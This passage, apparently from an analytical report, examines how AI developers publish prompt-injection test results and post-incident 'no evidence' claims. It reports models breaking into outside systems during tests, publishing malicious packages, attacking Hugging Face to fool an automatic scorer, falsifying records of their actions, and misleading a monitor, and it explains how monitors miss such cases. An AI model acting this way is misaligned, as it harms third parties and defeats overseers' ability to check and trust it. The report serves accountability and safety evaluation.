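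OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 8.5% within 15 attempts on the larger set of 1,810 attacks. This figure is not comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%, because Sol's rate was higher on the larger set than on the smaller one. These models are not the latest; Anthropic, for example, has since tested prompt injection on Claude Mythos 5.1.

Different tests can even reverse a ranking. OpenAI offers two other versions of GPT-5.6, called Terra and Luna.

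| Model | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | OpenAI's test of hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |

Sol is the most resistant of the three in the first test and the least resistant in the second. A customer who saw only one column could easily choose the wrong model for the job.

The attacker's skill also makes a large difference. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, by rewarding it for finding prompts that work. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human attackers succeeded in 13%. In the 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, however, humans did better than the automated attacker. A claim that "experts" or "automated tools" failed is therefore hard to interpret without evidence of how well they perform against other systems.

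Testing a model with the same attacker it was trained to resist will probably give a flattering result. OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it. On OpenAI's test of hidden instructions, the attack success rate fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an 18-fold improvement. On Gray Swan's attacks, it fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about a threefold improvement. Gray Swan's rates count success within 15 attempts, which makes improvements look smaller, but if attempts were independent, this would reduce an 18-fold improvement only to about 14-fold. Much of Astra's gain may therefore be specific to GPT-Red's style of attack, although Gray Swan's test confirms a substantial improvement.

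An attack's chance of success depends on the safeguards as well as the model. In the same 129 browser environments, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 was 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with Anthropic's May 2026 safeguards, and 0.08% with auto mode in July. Customers can rely on a rate that doesn't apply to them. VentureBeat points out that the 0.5% applied to Anthropic's own browser products, and that companies building their own products on the model through the API did not get those safeguards.

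The setting can matter more than any of this. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that withstood the 6,000 emails, also resisted all attacks in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards. When it operated a computer through the screen with extended thinking on, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, as VentureBeat reports, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Averaging the results from the two settings would not give an accurate failure rate for either.

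### Candour and advertising

In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared what four developers had published about prompt injection.

| Developer | What it tested | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings, with and without safeguards | In the browser, 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 in one setting, with known attacks | A resistance score of 0.963 |
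| Google | Gemini 3 | "Increased resistance", with no figure |
| Meta | Its separate protective software, on the public AgentDojo tasks | 17.6% without the software and 1.75% with it |

VentureBeat argues that Anthropic's 31.5%, the highest figure of the four, is more useful to a buyer than the other companies' lower or unpublished figures. A buyer who avoided the highest number would choose a company that had tested less or published less. Anthropic would then have a reason to leave the table out of its next report. VentureBeat proposes that buyers treat any setting without a published rate as untested, so that companies no longer gain an advantage by not publishing.

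That argument is reasonable, but nobody has shown that Anthropic lost any customers because of the 31.5% figure. The figure may even have helped sell the product. A high rate without safeguards makes the safeguards look very effective when it is printed beside 0.5%, and VentureBeat's article praised Anthropic for publishing it. A company that could not reduce the rate would have taken a much greater risk by reporting it.

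One worry is that published failure rates serve as advertising, since developers choose which tests to run, which to publish and when. Anthropic published the auto mode test, alongside a competitor's worse results, in an announcement defending the new default. Even sensible decisions about tests can make progress harder to follow. Anthropic has stopped reporting Gray Swan's older benchmark because its models were close to a perfect score, and OpenAI has dropped two of its own tests for a similar reason. A test that every new model passes is no use for comparing them. But the older benchmark gave good evidence of progress. Attackers with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and, according to Anthropic, about 5% to 6% of the time against Opus 4.7.

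Reporting the share of attacks resisted, rather than the share that succeeded, can also make a decline look small. OpenAI's resistance score fell from 0.998 for an earlier model to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, the share that succeeded rose more than 18-fold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI did not describe the lower score as a step backwards, whereas Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor in coding.

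Publishing an unflattering figure is better than publishing none, because readers can use it whatever the company's motive. The most promising way to protect readers against selective reporting is for an outside body to choose the attacks, run them on every model with and without safeguards, and publish all the results. Gray Swan's benchmark comes close to this, but the results appeared in the developers' own documents, and the two companies used different versions of the attack set within about six weeks of each other.

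### What a comparable report must state

The examples above suggest what a buyer needs in order to compare two published rates.

| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model, product version and date | A change to the model or its safeguards can make the result out of date within days |
| Setting, and what the agent could do there | Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting and gave way to most in another |
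| Results with safeguards on and off | If the attacks fail without safeguards, the test cannot show whether the safeguards work |
| Numbers of scenarios, attacks and attempts | Readers need them to calculate a bound |
| Successes by attempt and by scenario | The same results gave 0.56% and 32.5% for Opus 5 |
| A 95% range that allows for related runs | For the auto mode test, the bound is 4% by scenario and 0.42% by run |
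| Who devised the attacks, against which model, and whether they could adapt | Attacks tuned to an older model may say little about a new one |
| Whether the developer trained on attacks from the same source | The model may have learned to resist that source in particular |
| What counted as a success, and who checked | Successes that the checker misses make the rate too low |
| Share of ordinary tasks completed | A system that blocks everything has a success rate of zero |
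| Kinds of attack left out, and other tests run | Readers can see what the result does not cover, and whether the developer picked the best one |

With most of this information, Anthropic's claim about auto mode could have read:

In July 2026, we paid Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code 2.1.205 with Opus 5 in auto mode. The firm ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Attacks of this kind might still work reliably in up to about 4% of new scenarios. The firm had tuned the attacks to an older model, and they rarely worked on our latest models even without auto mode. The test did not cover other kinds of attack.

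This version takes less than half a minute to read and would have prepared users for a result like Rehberger's. It leaves out the share of ordinary tasks completed, which Anthropic would have had to measure separately.

Even a complete report describes the developer's test environment, not the buyer's. VentureBeat therefore advises companies to set a pass mark and then test an agent with their own instructions, permissions and data before using it. By the rule of three, ruling out a success rate above 0.1%, for example, takes about 3,000 independent attacks with no successes. Few companies could write that many distinct attacks, so a fixed limit or a person's approval is more practical than a test for actions that must almost never go wrong, such as large payments.

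## What "we found no evidence" means after an incident

After an incident, companies often report that they found no evidence of further harm. A company can truthfully write this whether it searched every record it has or hardly looked. As with a test in which no attack succeeded, readers need to know how likely the company was to find further harm if there was any.

### How much a search can find

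Suppose a search covers a fraction c of the activity in which incidents could have happened, and detects a fraction s of the incidents in the part it covers. If incidents are spread evenly across all the activity, the search finds a fraction c × s of them.

For example, if a company has records for 60% of its AI activity and its search detects half of the incidents in those records, it finds 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of all incidents. Out of ten incidents, it would find about three and miss about seven.

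The company may also find nothing. If N incidents happened and the search has an independent chance cs of finding each one, the chance that it misses them all is (1 − cs)^N. The table shows this chance for a company that had three incidents.

| Activity searched | Incidents recognised there | Incidents found overall | Chance of finding none of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 34% |
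| 60% | 90% | 54% | 10% |
| 95% | 50% | 48% | 14% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 0.3% |

With the weakest search, a company that had three incidents has about a one-in-three chance of honestly reporting none, so such a report should barely change anyone's mind. If a reader thought there was a 20% chance that a single incident had happened, a clean result would lower that to 15% with the weakest search and to about 3.5% with the strongest.

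A company can measure s, the share of incidents its search finds, by planting artificial incidents in its records, as Apollo Research did when it tested Claude Code's classifier. If the search finds 45 of 50 planted incidents, s is about 90% for incidents that resemble them.

Missing records limit what even a good search can find. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that switched off both the filters and the logging of what they flagged. A search of the usual log would have found no dangerous requests from these chats, because the log did not include these chats. Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts.

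### Anthropic's look-back reviews

A look-back review is a search of stored records for incidents that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic has documented unusually well how it searched for break-ins that Claude models carried out during security tests, and a company searching for past attacks would face the same problems.

Anthropic began the first review on 23 July and found three incidents the next day, among 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access. It published the incidents on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review, staff found a set of runs with internet access that the July search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January.

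The July search missed the January incident because the incident was not in the 141,006 runs it covered. Anthropic says it relied on AI agents to search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including those from security tests, many other evaluations and training runs. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

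The size of the search is weak evidence that it found every incident. The 141,006 runs in the July review contained three of the four known incidents, though they equal only about 0.03% of 481 million. Adding millions of transcripts from low-risk work does little to improve the chance of finding an incident. Investigators should therefore measure coverage mainly by how much of the riskiest activity they searched.

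Finding all four known incidents again is also weak evidence that the search recognises most incidents. A search that recognises only 47% of incidents would still recognise all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic knew about these four when it ran the search, so it could check that they turned up.

The words "of similar or worse severity" allowed for lesser cases. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed cases that the company considers much less severe. For example, Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. This does not contradict the September statement, but it would surprise a reader who remembered only "no other cases".

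### Estimating what two searches missed

Two overlapping searches can give an estimate of how many incidents remain undiscovered. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. Suppose search A finds 12 incidents, search B finds 10, and six of these are the same. Search B found half of A's incidents, so it probably finds about half of all incidents. Since it found 10, there were about 20:

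total ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the searches found 16 different incidents, so about four are still missing.

The method assumes that search B is as likely to find an incident that A missed as one that A found. This assumption fails when both searches use similar tools. Suppose there were really 40 incidents, and half of them left no sign that either search looks for. The searches could still find 12 and 10 of the other 20, with six in common. The estimate would again be 20, but the searches would have missed 24 incidents instead of four.

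For Anthropic's two searches, the formula gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which suggests that the searches missed none. This is weak evidence because the numbers are tiny and both searches relied on AI to examine transcripts.

Anthropic's tests show how such tools can share a blind spot. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which misled the monitor, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. With the model's reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

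In another incident, involving an internal research model, removing the reasoning had the opposite effect. The monitor flagged the incident only because the model had written that it was causing harm, and it flagged nothing when it saw only the actions and their results. A different tool searched the 481 million transcripts and found both incidents. Still, two searches that rely on a model's written reasoning may miss the same cases. An operator would learn more by comparing a transcript search with network records of the outside addresses that test machines contacted.

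### How Anthropic's explanation changed

On 30 July Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It considered its models' belief that the real systems were simulated to be arguably reasonable, because they had been told that they had no internet access.

By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also blamed the models, citing a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task and motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to suit what it is already doing. On 9 September, Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

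New experiments led to the change. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the systems were real, the model acknowledged this more often but behaved much the same. It abandoned its original route only when told outright that it was on the public internet.

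The experiments also undermined July's most hopeful finding, that Anthropic's newest model had stopped by itself once it realised its target was real. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the same model stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

Some later findings made the incidents look less serious. Anthropic now believes that all 15 outside systems that installed the malicious package belonged to security companies checking new packages for danger. A day after publishing the September assessment, Anthropic also corrected the time the package had been online from about 90 minutes to less than an hour, and the number of neighbouring systems the research model had entered from several to one.

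### When a supplier has the answer

All four incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, a security evaluation firm. Irregular's tests also led to break-ins by models from OpenAI and Meta. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked whether the same problem had affected any other clients. The firm replied that it was still investigating and could not give details. It said there were "no current open issues", but would not clarify whether this referred to faulty test environments or undisclosed incidents.

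Irregular may have had contractual or legal reasons not to answer, so its refusal is not evidence of more victims. But the list of three named developers may be incomplete. Each developer can search its own transcripts, but Irregular is best placed to know who else used the faulty environment.

### The public statements on the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face and OpenAI revealed the July intrusion in stages.

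| Statement | New | Clarified or corrected | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | An AI agent had reached some internal datasets and credentials | – | Whose model it was, and whether the intrusion affected customers' data |
| OpenAI, 21 July | OpenAI's models had broken in during a hacking test | The identity of the intruder | When OpenAI found out, and what else the models had reached |
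| OpenAI, 28 July | The models had also used four accounts on four other services | The unnamed model was a research prototype, not an upcoming product | The names of the services, and when OpenAI found out |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Missed warnings since May, a detailed timeline and the extent of the break-in | The models' motive, and how OpenAI discovered its part | The exact prompt, and why staff let the test continue in June |

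On 16 July, Hugging Face said it had "found no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and apps, and described the software it distributes as "verified clean". The second claim is stronger because it means someone checked the software and it passed.

OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its models had been intent on finding solutions to the test. The outside review later found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed their motive.

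The 21 July statement also credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally. The August report shows that the team's alert concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own network, six days after Hugging Face had ended the break-in.

By 24 July, AI executives were demanding more details, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune (2026). Four days later, OpenAI added the four accounts to its disclosure. The models had used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and had only read from the other two. OpenAI said it had "not identified any other activity at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face break-in, which again did not rule out lesser cases. It also mentioned a few accounts that models had accessed in other evaluations.

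Hugging Face also quietly corrected its account on 29 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The correction made clear that the agents had hacked only an unsecured application that a Modal customer ran on the cloud service, not Modal itself.

In August OpenAI gave the extent of the break-in. Agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI also disclosed that on 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, agents in an unrelated training run had used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository there. OpenAI says it has "no evidence" that the two events are connected.

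Forlini points out that the August report still left out the exact prompt, although the outside reviewers said its main restriction was to use only one specified vulnerability. In September, researchers said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten undisclosed sites, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Some may be among the text-sharing and screenshot services that OpenAI mentioned but did not name in July.

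### Misleading statements in ordinary security

Companies can be penalised for playing down what they know. In October 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced penalties against four technology companies over their statements about intrusions linked to the hacking of SolarWinds, a software supplier. Unisys agreed to pay $4 million, Avaya $1 million, Check Point $995,000 and Mimecast $990,000. None admitted or denied the SEC's findings.

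According to the SEC, Unisys described the risk of cyberattacks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions in which attackers had taken gigabytes of data. Avaya reported that an attacker had accessed a limited number of emails, but knew that the attacker had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage.

These cases depended on what the companies already knew. A company that barely searches is harder to punish, because it can honestly report that it found nothing. Reporting duties have the same weakness because, as The Next Web notes, they begin only when a company knows about an incident. Regulators could reduce the incentive not to search by requiring companies to describe their searches.

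An honest search can also produce a badly wrong estimate. In early November 2023 Okta, which manages logins for other companies, reported that an intruder had accessed files belonging to 134 of its customers, fewer than 1%. Later that month it said the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of all users of its main customer support system.

Okta had tried to recreate a report that the intruder had downloaded, but had left filters on, so its version contained far fewer people. Staff noticed the mistake when they compared their file's size with the download size recorded in the security logs.

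### What outside reviewers could see

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study its agents' behaviour. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, none of which covered the company's own investigation or its planned repairs.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published review. Wijk and colleagues state that they note any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

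The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI gave them more, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also had over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the research model responsible for most of the attack.

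Their review is a good example of how to measure coverage. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they put their coverage of that activity at a little over 90%.

The reviewers were less sure how much they had recognised in those transcripts. A classifier found 96 in which agents had falsified records of their actions, but it missed several other cases, including one by the agent that had started the board, so the true number is probably higher. The classifier and most of the other analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the reviewers could not rule out that it had misled them.

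The reviewers also knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. They acknowledge that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but stand by their conclusions. They published the review on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report, which they had not seen beforehand, so the two reports don't necessarily confirm each other on every point.

METR's agreement with Anthropic, announced in September, has broader terms. It initially runs for eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the reviewers. METR had not yet reported its findings when Anthropic published its own assessment on 9 September.

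### Early statements and complete ones

Early statements let other people act. On 16 July Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens, advice that would have been much less useful six weeks later. OpenAI's statement of 21 July led Anthropic to start its own search two days later, and by 27 July Anthropic was notifying organisations that had not noticed the break-ins. If OpenAI had waited for its full report on 26 August, those organisations might not have found out for another five weeks.

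Early explanations are often wrong, and readers may never see the correction. Anthropic attributes the limits of its July analysis partly to its wish to disclose quickly. But it could have avoided the mistake without delaying disclosure by first reporting only what the models did, then explaining why once it had tested the explanation. OpenAI could have done the same with its models' motive.

The best approach is to publish the known facts and any advice to users early, give a date for the next update, and explain the causes later. A claim to have found no evidence can also appear early if it includes the limits of the search. For the invented company whose email assistants leaked invoices, it might read:

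> We searched the mail server's records for all 200 assistants from 1 September to 8 October. Two assistants had sent invoices to an unapproved address, and we found no others. As a test, we planted 20 artificial leaks in a copy of the records, and the search found 19. We no longer have records from before September. We will publish an update on 30 October.
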